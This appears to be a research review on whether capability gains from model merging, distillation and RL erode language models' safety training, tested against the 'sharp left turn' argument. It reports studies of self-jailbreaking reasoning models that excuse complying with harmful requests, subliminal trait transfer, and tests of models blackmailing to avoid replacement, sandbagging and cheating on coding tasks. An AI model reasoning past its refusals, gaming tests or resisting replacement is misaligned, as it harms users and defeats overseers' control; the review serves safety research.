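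Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the format of the recipient's text is the main cause, but their follow-up, which gave the template to only one of the two models, points more towards a match between the models' formats. For Gemma, compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.3 per cent when only the recipient had the template, slightly lower than when neither model had it, and 51.4 per cent when both did. For Llama on HarmBench, both mismatched versions stayed close to the original 12.2 per cent, while both matched versions were far worse.

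When another follow-up put half the examples in each format, Llama complied with 23.1 per cent of HarmBench requests, less than with either format alone. So, at least in that model, safety doesn't decline steadily as the amount of chat-formatted text increases, and the result of a single distillation run could easily be misleading.

The gain in ability is doubtful. The researchers measured it with ROUGE-L, which scores how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. Gemma's average rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template and to 23.6 without it. Training on Dolly's short answers would teach a model to write in that style, which could raise the overlap without making the model better at anything. The recipients with the largest gains in overlap also tended to lose the most safety, but this may only mean that they had changed more.

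Safety fell in this setup even though the donors had been through safety training, the data was benign and the recipients probably gained little real ability. That is worrying for a composition experiment, because nothing in the setup looks dangerous. Reflection's distillation of Beam reduced refusals far less, but Beam had a teacher for safety throughout.

### Passing safety between models

If distillation can transfer skill, it may also be able to transfer safety. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested this with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned safety during pretraining. Its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safe text, dialogues containing refusals and educational articles. After the usual chat and safety training, SafeLM was very safe but not very capable, scoring 26.6 per cent on a four-choice test of general knowledge,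 where guessing gives about 25 per cent.

Shang and colleagues used safety prompts to distill SafeLM into an ordinary model of the same size, both on-policy, using the recipient's own text, and off-policy, using SafeLM's. A third model had only conventional safety training. They then trained every model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested compliance with harmful requests before and after.

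Before the mathematics training, all three models looked very safe. The on-policy model complied with 0.2 per cent of harmful requests, the off-policy model with 0.3 per cent and the conventionally trained model with 2.6 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 5.2, 15.5 and 14.2 per cent. Testing only before the training would have shown no meaningful difference between the two distilled models, but the off-policy model's compliance rate then rose about three times as much as the on-policy model's. Refusal rates before a capability gain can therefore be a poor guide to how much of a model's safety will survive it.

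The two versions differed in their loss as well as in whose text the recipient learned from. The on-policy version used reverse KL and the off-policy version used forward KL, which takes the donor's probabilities as its first argument, so the choice of loss may explain part of the result. The donor's training also mattered. When Shang and colleagues used on-policy distillation from a donor with only conventional safety training, compliance rose to 15.8 per cent after the mathematics training.

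The benefit was weaker in larger models from another family. After mathematics training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 11.6 per cent of harmful requests with SafeLM's help and 18.7 per cent with conventional safety training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.9 and 16.7 per cent. The benefit was greater in a model that processes images as well as text. After training on science questions, its compliance rose from zero to 8.8 per cent with SafeLM's help and from zero to 33.3 per cent with conventional safety training.

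This is a composition experiment in reverse, since the donor supplies safety and ordinary training on examples adds the ability later. It suggests that how a model learned to be safe partly determines how well its safety withstands later training, which would apply to any capability gain. But Shang and colleagues measured general ability only before the mathematics training, so their results don't show how much ability each model gained relative to the safety it lost.

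### How much capability did these models gain?

The table restates every safety result as a percentage of failures, so lower is better. For merges, "before" means the safety-trained parent.

| Study and method | Ability, before → after | Safety failures, before → after | Safety data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors*: adding a medical model | Medical tests: 58.1 → 61.3 | Red-team prompts: 1.2 → 1.7 | No |
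| The same: adding a financial model | Financial tests: 70.8 → 74.1 | Red-team prompts: 1.2 → 2.1 | No |
| Roy and colleagues: averaging, Llama | Reasoning: 69.2 → 78.4 | Toxic answers: 6.1 → 22.7 | No |
| The same: AlignMerge, Llama | Reasoning: 69.2 → 79.6 | Toxic answers: 6.1 → 8.3 | Yes |
| Hu, Minixhofer and Collier: a tenth of the way to the base model, Gemma | General knowledge and reasoning: 39.8 → 41.4 | ToxiGen: 13.6 → 41.8 | No |
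| Budathoki and colleagues: distillation with chat template, Gemma | Overlap with reference answers: 22.4 → 30.2 | SORRY-Bench: 16.0 → 51.4 | No |
| The same: without chat template, Gemma | Overlap with reference answers: 22.4 → 23.6 | SORRY-Bench: 16.0 → 19.2 | No |
| Shang and colleagues: on-policy safety distillation, then mathematics training | Not measured after mathematics training | Harmful requests: 0.2 → 5.2 | Yes, before the mathematics |
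| The same: off-policy | Not measured after mathematics training | Harmful requests: 0.3 → 15.5 | Yes, before the mathematics |

Only the first two studies measured a clear gain in ability from a donor. The gain was about three points in a specialist subject in the MergeAlign study and about ten points in reasoning in Roy and colleagues' study. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier instead blended two versions of the same model in different proportions. Their best Gemma blend for general knowledge and reasoning gained 4.4 points in those areas but lost 17 on hard mathematics, so it is hard to call it more capable overall.

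The largest losses of safety in the table didn't come with the largest gains in ability. Moving a model slightly back towards a base model reduced safety more than adding a medical specialist did, and distillation on harmless instructions reduced it more than either. If safety failed because a model had become too capable for its safety training, larger gains in ability should generally come with larger losses of safety. The tests and models differ too much to be sure, but most of the loss here looks like a side effect of changing the model rather than of making it more capable.

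*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three merging methods. Merging to improve alignment sometimes made the models' text degenerate, even when their overall performance seemed to improve. An experimenter should therefore read some of a merged model's answers before interpreting its benchmark scores.

### What the safety tests measured

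Almost every safety result above comes from asking a model for something harmful or checking its text for toxicity, with another program judging the output. Budathoki and colleagues used four test sets, as did Shang and colleagues, and all of them consist of harmful requests. None of the studies in the table tested whether a model would deceive someone, pursue a goal of its own or misuse tools during a long task. These behaviors are much closer to what Soares fears than rude or dangerous answers in a chat.

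Some of the behaviour that counts as safe is also fairly trivial. The MergeAlign paper illustrates its success with a question about how to make a walkway slippery. The medical model listed methods, whereas the merged model advised against it because people might fall. The behaviour did change, but a system could give the same advice whatever its goals were.

Roy and colleagues also scored how cleanly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe prompts. This score could reveal damage that doesn't yet appear in the model's answers. But AlignMerge uses the same score to choose its weights, so a good result on it is less impressive than one on toxicity.

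Researchers can test merges for more than harmlessness. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) merged models trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and compared twelve merging methods with three ways of mixing the training data. They defined honesty as avoiding invention and misinformation, so they didn't test whether a model would lie to its developers to avoid being retrained. None of the models was merged in to add a new capability, so the study can't show whether honesty survives such an addition.

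Specialist subjects need their own tests too. In medicine, Song and Zheng count factual accuracy and appropriate uncertainty as part of safety, and they regard adding clinical expertise without weakening such safeguards as an open problem. The MergeAlign medical model refused almost every harmful request, but the researchers left tests of medical safety for future work, so the model could have passed all their safety tests and still confidently given a patient the wrong dose.

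## Why is safety lost when it is lost?

A recipient model can start complying with harmful requests for at least three reasons. Adding the new ability may have overwritten the weights that produced its refusals. The model may have copied the behaviour of a less safe donor. Or it may still recognise that a request is harmful but reason its way to answering anyway. Only the third resembles the sharp left turn, although the other two can lower the refusal rate just as much.

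### Overwriting

Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when they learn a new one, because the same weights serve both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model learns to refuse through training, so it can lose this behavior in the same way, even if the new training doesn't make it more capable overall.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model will forget. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model mathematics, chemistry or tool use, either by RL or by supervised finetuning, which trains a model on examples of correct answers. They tested dozens of versions, trained with different settings, on general knowledge, common sense, coding and other skills unrelated to the new task. As the RL versions got better at the new task, their scores on the old skills hardly changed. The finetuned versions improved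 only by losing old skills, and the loss was steepest when the new task was mathematics.

To find out why, the team trained a very small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, and likewise for odd ones, so the network could get every digit right in many different ways. How much it forgot about clothing depended closely on

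*D* = average over *x* of KL(π₀(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))

where *x* is an input from the new task, π₀ is the original model's probabilities and π is the trained model's. A curve based on *D* alone explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whether the network had learned by RL or from labels. In the language models, a similar curve explained 71 per cent.

Two equally accurate networks can have very different values of *D*. Suppose the original network, when shown a 4, gives the label 4 a probability of 0.6, the label 8 a probability of 0.2 and the odd labels a combined 0.2. After training, two networks both give the odd labels a combined 0.01. The first keeps the 4 three times as likely as the 8, while the second has learned to label even digits 8 and gives the 4 only 0.01. Both are right 99 per cent of the time, because any even label counts as correct, but the divergence *D* is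 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second.

RL tends to find a solution close to the original model because it reinforces answers the model already gives. But Shenfeld and colleagues also showed that RL isn't essential for limiting forgetting. They worked out which labels would keep the small network as close as possible to the original while getting every digit right, and a network trained on those labels forgot even less than the RL version. A model trained on answers from an RL-trained model forgot about as much as the RL-trained model did. This is encouraging for composition experiments because it suggests that distillation on the right text could reproduce the side effects of RL as well as its gains. However, the team measured the loss of general skills, and refusals might not follow the same pattern.

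Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) did include safety in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested each model on the tasks it hadn't been trained on, including two sets of safety prompts. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the arithmetic game from a larger model's answers, it gained 25.5 points on the game and lost an average of 36.4 points elsewhere. With RL, it gained 60.4 points on the game and lost nothing elsewhere. The average includes the safety prompts, so it doesn't show how much safety alone changed.

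The relationship with KL divergence was weaker in these experiments. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation. Some cases are hard to fit to any simple law. A small Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to general knowledge questions lost 14 points elsewhere with a divergence of 3.0, while a small Llama model that learned the arithmetic game by RL lost nothing with a divergence of 70.6. The divergence is probably summed over all the tokens of an answer, in which case tasks with longer answers would get larger values and a direct comparison between tasks would be unfair. Within each task, RL still had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

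Chen and colleagues attribute this to on-policy data, text the model writes as it learns. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler RL algorithm caused about as little forgetting as the standard one. Supervised finetuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. So an off-policy composition experiment may exaggerate the overwriting that RL would cause, and an on-policy one may estimate it more closely.

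RL isn't immune to forgetting, though. In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues moved the new task further and further from anything the model already did, and RL began to forget too. This matters for sharp jumps, because a large gain in ability requires a large change in the model's answers however it learns. If its chance of solving a problem rises from *p* to *q*, the divergence on that problem is at least

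*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

A rise from 90 to 99 per cent needs a divergence of only 0.14, but a rise from 1 to 99 per cent needs at least 4.50. If refusals roughly follow Shenfeld's curve, a sharp jump could overwrite safety training simply because it is large. That would be a real danger, but it wouldn't come from a system reasoning about its goals, and more refusal training might repair the damage.

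A more recent study, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), casts doubt on the importance of on-policy data. It points out that comparisons of RL with finetuning change several things at once, such as the objective and how much feedback the model gets per answer. To separate these, the team distilled medical reasoning, science or arithmetic from donors with 8 billion parameters into recipients with 1 billion. They independently varied which model wrote the training text, the direction of KL divergence in the loss, and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

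The learning rate mattered most. The recipients' average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. The lower rate also left 85 to 90 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, compared with 52 to 60 per cent at the higher rate. The source of the training text made much less difference, and in further runs on arithmetic, the off-policy recipients forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison.

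The recipients didn't have to forget to learn. With forward KL, which pushes the recipient to cover everything the donor might write, they reached about 71 to 73 per cent accuracy on the new tasks at either learning rate. Chen and colleagues had found that when a model trained on its own correct answers, a lower rate reduced forgetting but also left it worse at the new task. The donor's full probabilities may explain the difference, because they carry much more information per token. The recipients in the newer study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is too early to say that learning rate matters more than on-policy data in large models.

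These results make it risky to draw conclusions from a single loss of safety. Two experimenters could distil the same donor into the same recipient, get the same gain in ability and report very different losses of safety because one chose a higher learning rate. A useful check would be to train another copy of the recipient at the same rate on text that teaches it nothing new, until its answers have changed about as much. If its refusals fall just as much, the added ability isn't the cause. Budathoki and colleagues' distillation on ordinary instructions was close to such a control, and some of their recipients still lost much of their safety.

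### Copying the donor

A recipient will learn to comply with harmful requests if it trains on a donor's answers to them. It can also pick up a donor's traits from text that has nothing to do with those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their procedure. They gave a donor a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then finetuned a recipient on the numbers, and it showed the donor's preference when asked about animals. Filtering out every reference to the trait didn't prevent this. The effect was most consistent when both models came from the same original.

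Their theory explains why a shared origin should help. Let θ₀ be the weights the two models started with and θ₀ + Δ the donor's weights, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. The recipient starts at θ₀ and takes one training step towards the donor's outputs on some set of inputs. If the matrix *J* describes how small changes to the weights affect those outputs, then the outputs differ by about *J*Δ, and a step that reduces the squared difference moves the recipient's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the donor's own change is

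Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖²

which can't be negative. The recipient therefore moves partly towards the donor, or at worst not at all, whatever the inputs are about. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, this theory covers only a single step from shared weights, whereas real distillation takes many.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined the models' activations. Instructing a model to love cats shifts its activations in a particular direction. Adding that shift to an uninstructed model, which researchers call steering, makes it favour cats too. When a recipient trained on the donor's numbers, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction. Undoing the shift in the recipient removed more than half of the acquired preference. Removing the corresponding shift from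 the donor while it wrote the numbers removed almost all of the effect. Steering couldn't produce a preference for four animals, and recipients didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

Blank and colleagues also argued that the effect doesn't cross between different models, because each represents cats in its own way. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it does, but usually much more weakly. They compared each recipient with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When donor and recipient were the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of recipients named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training text in a different order, 19 per cent of recipients beat every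 control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. A few of these unrelated pairs showed large effects, up to 61 points.

The preference also transferred through on-policy distillation on ordinary text. Much of this transfer can be explained by the donor giving animal words higher probabilities even in unrelated text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, the transfer fell sharply, although some remained. A donor that rarely refuses might similarly pass on its tendency to comply through the probabilities it gives to words that usually begin a refusal.

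A mathematics donor whose makers removed its refusals could weaken a recipient's refusals through subliminal learning, even if every solution it wrote were harmless. The conditions for this are common in composition experiments, because merging requires a shared ancestor and companies often distil specialists into a copy of the model those specialists came from. The effect on refusals is still a guess, because the subliminal learning experiments described above involved favourite animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning on seven further tasks and warns that the most dangerous trait would be one that nobody had thought to test for.

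How the recipient is trained affects how much it copies from the donor. Piskorz and colleagues told a donor to reason in Spanish and checked whether the recipient started answering in Spanish. Under most combinations of training text and loss, the recipient switched almost completely to Spanish, but it mostly kept to English when it trained on its own text with a reverse KL loss. The team suspects that once the recipient has begun an answer in English, even a donor with Spanish instructions predicts that the answer will continue in English. Tang and colleagues still passed on animal preferences using the same combination, so it protects against only some traits.

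A safe donor doesn't guarantee a safe recipient either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three chat models safer by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1 per cent of the time, less often than any of the recipients did. After training, all three recipients gave unsafe answers more often than before, although the increase for Llama could be due to chance.

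About a third of o1-mini's answers carefully discussed a sensitive subject rather than simply refusing. The researchers removed these answers and repeated the training. They also tested each model's math ability with GSM8K.

| Recipient | Unsafe answers: before | After all answers | After simple refusals only | Maths score: before | After all answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
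| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to a mixture of the careful discussions, weaknesses inherited from o1-mini and forgetting. Forgetting is probably not the only cause, because in their own results the recipients lost about as much mathematical ability from the simple refusals as from the full set, but the simple refusals made two of them safer. The most natural explanation is that the recipients copied o1-mini's willingness to discuss dangerous subjects without its judgement about where to stop. If so, a recipient can become less safe by imitating behaviour that is safe in the donor.

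Sometimes a recipient's unsafe behaviour predates its training by the donor. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used seven donors to train six recipients to reason about safety rules before answering. Larger donors gave fewer harmful answers themselves, but they didn't reliably produce safer recipients. When a recipient answered unsafely, its probabilities and activations tended to be closer to those it had before this training. The researchers then took eight answers to each prompt and kept the one whose activations were least like the earlier model's. On average, this reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on three tests.

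If a recipient is less safe than its donor, the donor may not be the cause. The training may just have failed to replace the recipient's earlier behaviour. An experimenter can test for copying more directly by using two donors with similar ability, one that refuses harmful requests and one that complies. If only the compliant donor makes the recipient less safe, the loss comes from that donor's behaviour, not from the ability both donors share.

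### Reasoning around the training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes a failure that looks much more like the one Soares fears. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, for example by claiming a good reason for a harmful request. The paper found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code often supply such an excuse themselves when the user offers none.

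In one study, nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the chat models they came from each received 313 plainly harmful requests. The chat models complied with fewer than 5 per cent. After training on mathematics, code or similar problems, the reasoning models complied with 60 to 95 per cent. In 20 to 60 per cent of those cases, the model's written reasoning contained at least one sentence that justified answering a request it had reason to refuse. The model might assume that the user had a good purpose or that the situation was hypothetical, or dwell on a possible benefit.

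The researchers used GPT-5 to find these sentences and checked it against 250 pieces of reasoning they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 found 93 per cent of the pieces that contained a justification, and it was right in about 94 per cent of the cases it flagged.

The models seemed able to identify the requests as harmful. In more than 85 per cent of the cases with a justification, the reasoning also acknowledged the harm. When asked directly whether each request was safe, the models correctly answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 per cent of the time. The acknowledgements in the reasoning are better evidence because they were unprompted. Every request in the set was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" to the direct question would have scored 100 per cent.

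Yong and Bach contrast this with forgetting, in which training wipes out the tendency to refuse. They searched the 1,000 science and puzzle examples used to train the s1.1 models and found none of the phrases those models often used to excuse themselves, so the models had not learned the excuses by copying them word for word. Jiang and colleagues had found that reasoning models became much safer when they had to answer without thinking first, which fits the idea that the reasoning causes some of the loss of safety.

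To test whether self-justifying sentences make the model comply, the researchers identified two directions in the activations of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful a request seems. In 102 hand-checked cases, a self-justifying sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, the scores hardly changed. Shifting the activations towards higher perceived harmfulness right after the excuse made the model refuse more often. The self-justifying sentences therefore seem to help cause the compliance.

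But the model was already more willing to comply before it had written any reasoning. At the last token of the request, its compliance score was strongly positive, while the original chat model's was strongly negative. Training on science problems had apparently weakened refusals directly, much as overwriting would, and the excuses then made the model even more willing to comply. For every model, at least 40 per cent of the harmful answers came without a detected excuse. Yong and Bach accept that other mechanisms may explain those answers.

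The models might also have copied some of their tendency to comply from a donor model. Most of the nine learned from worked examples, and DeepSeek made two of them by distilling its R1 model. Two models trained only with RL gave similar results, which counts against this explanation, but one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, had started from a distilled model. Only the other, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, is fairly clean evidence that the behaviour can arise without a donor.

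The compliance figures also need careful reading. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted anything above 1 as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. They also limited the models to 500 tokens of reasoning when testing safety, but allowed up to 8,000 when testing ability. A short limit might cut off the reasoning before it led to a refusal, or before it produced a justification for complying, so the results could be quite different at the lengths people actually use.

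The behaviour was easy to reduce. The researchers retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from its original chat version, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science examples. It then refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests, and its reasoning was about as good as before. The same treatment cut a Llama model's compliance from 81.7 to 8.1 per cent. The retrained Qwen model still complied with 19.7 per cent of one large collection of jailbreaks, compared with 90.7 per cent for the version trained without safety examples.

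This shows that refusals and the new reasoning ability can coexist if the model learns both together. It doesn't show that 50 examples would repair a model after the damage, because the team added them during training, not afterwards. In about 37 per cent of its safe answers, the retrained model still made an excuse in its reasoning before refusing.

### Is this the reasoning that Soares describes?

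Soares expects a better reasoner to get around a trained restriction, and Yong and Bach's models did something similar. After practice at reasoning, they still recognized that a request was harmful but reasoned their way out of refusing, which nobody had trained them to do. If a developer had tested only the original chat models, the results would have been very reassuring but wrong about the reasoning versions.

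In Soares's shutdown example, though, the system reasons to protect its own goal, whereas the self-jailbreaking models were trying to satisfy a user. Their excuses were about what the user might want and whether answering was acceptable, not how refusing would affect the model. The study shows no model protecting a goal of its own, but its single-request tests gave models little chance to do so. The results therefore neither confirm nor count against Soares's prediction about goals.

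The models also reasoned badly, inventing facts about the user that nothing in the request supported. Soares's imaginary company, OpenMind, trained its system out of similar wishful thinking, and he expects that training to hold through the sharp left turn. On his account, a model that reasoned better should be less prone to invent a harmless purpose for a harmful request. Self-jailbreaking might then be a weakness of mediocre reasoners that fades as they improve, the opposite of a sharp left turn, in which safety is lost as capability grows.

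A defender of the analogy could answer that these models do have something like a goal, which is to complete the task. On this view, training on mathematics and code rewards finding answers, and a refusal prevents the model from giving one, so its reasoning produces an excuse to comply. As in Soares's argument, a trained restriction gives way to reasoning that serves some other end, and this doesn't require the model to care about its own survival. Such a goal would also explain why the behaviour spreads from mathematics to unrelated requests.

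This reply is plausible, but the study supports only part of it. An excuse could equally come from a general increase in compliance, which appeared in the activations before any reasoning began. To distinguish the two, researchers could give the model a task it can finish only by ignoring an instruction to stop, with no user pressing it to continue. If better reasoning made the model ignore the instruction more often, and its reasoning included the point that stopping would leave the task unfinished, that would be much closer to the instrumental reasoning Soares describes than any excuse made on a user's behalf.

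The 50 safety examples are also ambiguous evidence. Such a small remedy is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning inevitably erodes safety training. Soares could reply that he expects exactly this sort of patch to work until the system becomes more capable, and the excuses that survived in the retrained model give him some support. Researchers could test this by repeating the remedy on increasingly capable models. If stronger reasoners needed many more examples to reach the same refusal rate, the patch would be becoming less effective, as he predicts. A constant or falling number would suggest that safety training can remain effective as capability grows.

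## Do capability gains from training itself affect safety in the same way?

Most of the evidence so far comes from merging and distillation, but a sharp left turn would more likely happen while a system was learning for itself. Companies already get large capability gains from this kind of learning through RL. If those gains damage safety in the same way as merging and distillation, experiments with merging and distillation are a reasonable substitute for studying RL directly. If RL does a different kind of damage, those experiments could raise false alarms and still miss the real danger.

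### Three ways to make a reasoning model

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reasoning models with five chat models of similar sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning models came from supervised finetuning (SFT) on worked examples, RL, or distillation from a stronger model. Each model had to continue offensive sentences, agree or disagree with stereotypes, judge whether an action was wrong, and respond to requests for other people's email addresses and passwords. The table gives the average for each training method, in per cent.

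| Measure | Chat models | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of continuations | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompt | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Private details leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

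The SFT models look worst. Even when the instructions forbade toxic text, they scored 40.9 for toxicity, against 13.5 for the chat models. But some of the SFT results look more like a problem with the answer format than a loss of safety. The smallest SFT model refused every harmless moral question when the prompt contained no examples, but refused none when it contained five, so the prompt without examples may not have made the expected form of answer clear.

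Kini and colleagues did not match capability across the three routes. They report mathematics scores only for the smallest models, and at that size the SFT route, which had some of the largest safety losses, produced a model that did worse at mathematics than the chat model. They also tested responses to adversarial requests for harmful help, which is the test closest to the refusal tests in most composition experiments. Safety on it fell from 80 to 20 per cent, but they ran this test only on the distilled models, so the result can't be used to rank the routes.

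The averages are also misleading because the first column includes all five chat models, while each route has counterparts for only some of them. If each reasoning model is compared only with its own counterpart, RL looks worst on toxicity, with a rise of about 22 points, compared with about 18 for SFT and almost none for distillation. The distillation average combines rises of more than 11 points in two models with falls of 17 and 5 points in the other two.

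### What RL added to a distilled model

The case against RL weakens when we consider which models the RL models were trained from. The smallest, DeepScaleR, started from DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, according to its developer Agentica's description, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, not from the chat model that Kini and colleagues compared it with. Their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models therefore show how RL changed the model it was actually applied to.

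| Measure (%) | Chat model | SFT | Distilled | RL, starting from the distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, a mathematics test | 49.8 | 42.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 6.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| Toxicity | 11.9 | 40.4 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompt | 16.0 | 15.6 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Private details leaked, after examples of refusing | 42.2 | 88.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

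RL raised the AIME score from 5 to 13 problems out of 30, while toxicity hardly changed. Agentica reports a smaller improvement on AIME, 15 per cent, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Most of the difference in toxicity and stereotyping between DeepScaleR and the chat model was already present in the distilled model.

Kini and colleagues attribute the toxicity to RL itself, because a second RL model, *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*, was trained on code instead of mathematics and was about as toxic as DeepScaleR. But Agentica lists the same distilled model as the starting point for DeepCoder as for DeepScaleR, so both probably inherited the toxicity. The RL average for stereotyping is even less informative, because DeepScaleR gave stereotyped answers 43 per cent of the time and the other two RL models almost never did.

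This fits the earlier finding that RL tends to cause less forgetting than finetuning. However, the distilled model was already about twice as toxic as the chat model, so it may have had little trained safety left to lose. We therefore can't tell from DeepScaleR how RL would affect a model whose safety was intact. The other two RL models in the toxicity test, both Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, were about four times as toxic as their chat counterpart. RL could be the cause, but they are finished products whose training probably differed from the chat model's in other ways too. A similar doubt applies to the distilled models, because DeepSeek didn't necessarily start from a chat model of the same size.

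Kini and colleagues suggest that models lose safety when training moves their output far from the chat model's. They measure the distance with KL divergence, and for a reasoning model it has two parts:

*D*(*z*, *y* | *x*) = *D*(*z* | *x*) + average over *z* of *D*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* the written reasoning and *y* the final answer. The total can be large just because the model now reasons at length, even if it and the chat model would give nearly the same answer after the same reasoning. For example, a thousand reasoning tokens that each contribute 0.35 add up to 350.

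On the toxicity prompts, the divergence from the chat model was 474 for the small SFT model, 357 for the distilled model and 346 for DeepScaleR. The SFT model had both the largest divergence and the highest toxicity. This supports the theory only weakly, because there were just three models and one was trained from another. Kini and colleagues call this analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

### Alignment first, capability second

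OpenAI's midtraining experiment avoids these doubts about ancestry because one team made all the models. The team made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. It trained the first on 230,000 documents about AIs that faced a choice and behaved well, and the second on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. It left this stage out for the third. Tice and colleagues had created the documents, which included imaginary news articles, textbook chapters and film plots.

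All three versions then went through the same reasoning training, which was finetuning followed by RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. Afterwards they scored about equally well on hard science questions and competitive programming.

This order is close to the one in Soares's argument, and there is no donor whose behaviour the model could have copied. The version trained on bad examples is also a useful control. If it ends up behaving like the version trained on good examples, the earlier training no longer affects behaviour, however RL changed the three versions.

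The earlier training still affected the models' answers to questions that resembled the training documents. These were multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs with a chance to misbehave. The version trained on good examples chose the aligned action most often, and the version trained on bad examples chose it least often. The gap was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues found in their own models, which chose the aligned action about 75 and 60 per cent of the time. It was even smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less like the training documents.

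The difference mostly disappeared in conversation. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations and willingness to remove safety checks, and the two versions scored about the same on five. The version trained on good examples was less willing to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the version that wasn't trained on the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whether the examples were good or bad.

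The final tests gave the models tasks to carry out. Some tested whether a model would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. Others were coding problems with impossible requirements, which a model could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

The documents may never have affected behaviour in new situations, in which case RL had nothing to erase there. So this result isn't clearly a small sharp left turn, in which reasoning ability carries over to new situations and alignment doesn't. Scores also rose during RL on every chat test except blackmail, so RL seems to have improved behaviour in general. If greater capability by itself wore down alignment, those scores should have fallen.

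OpenAI also left safety training out of the experiment to isolate the effect of the documents, so the models had read stories about well-behaved AIs but had not practised refusing anything. The rising scores might show that a model with little initial alignment got better at understanding what a situation calls for. They might also reflect a growing ability to recognise tests, which OpenAI did not control for. The result is therefore better evidence about how far alignment learned from stories generalises than about whether trained refusals persist as capabilities grow.

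In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues first taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, then trained them not to. Finally, they finetuned the models on 6,000 examples of reasoning unrelated to cheating.

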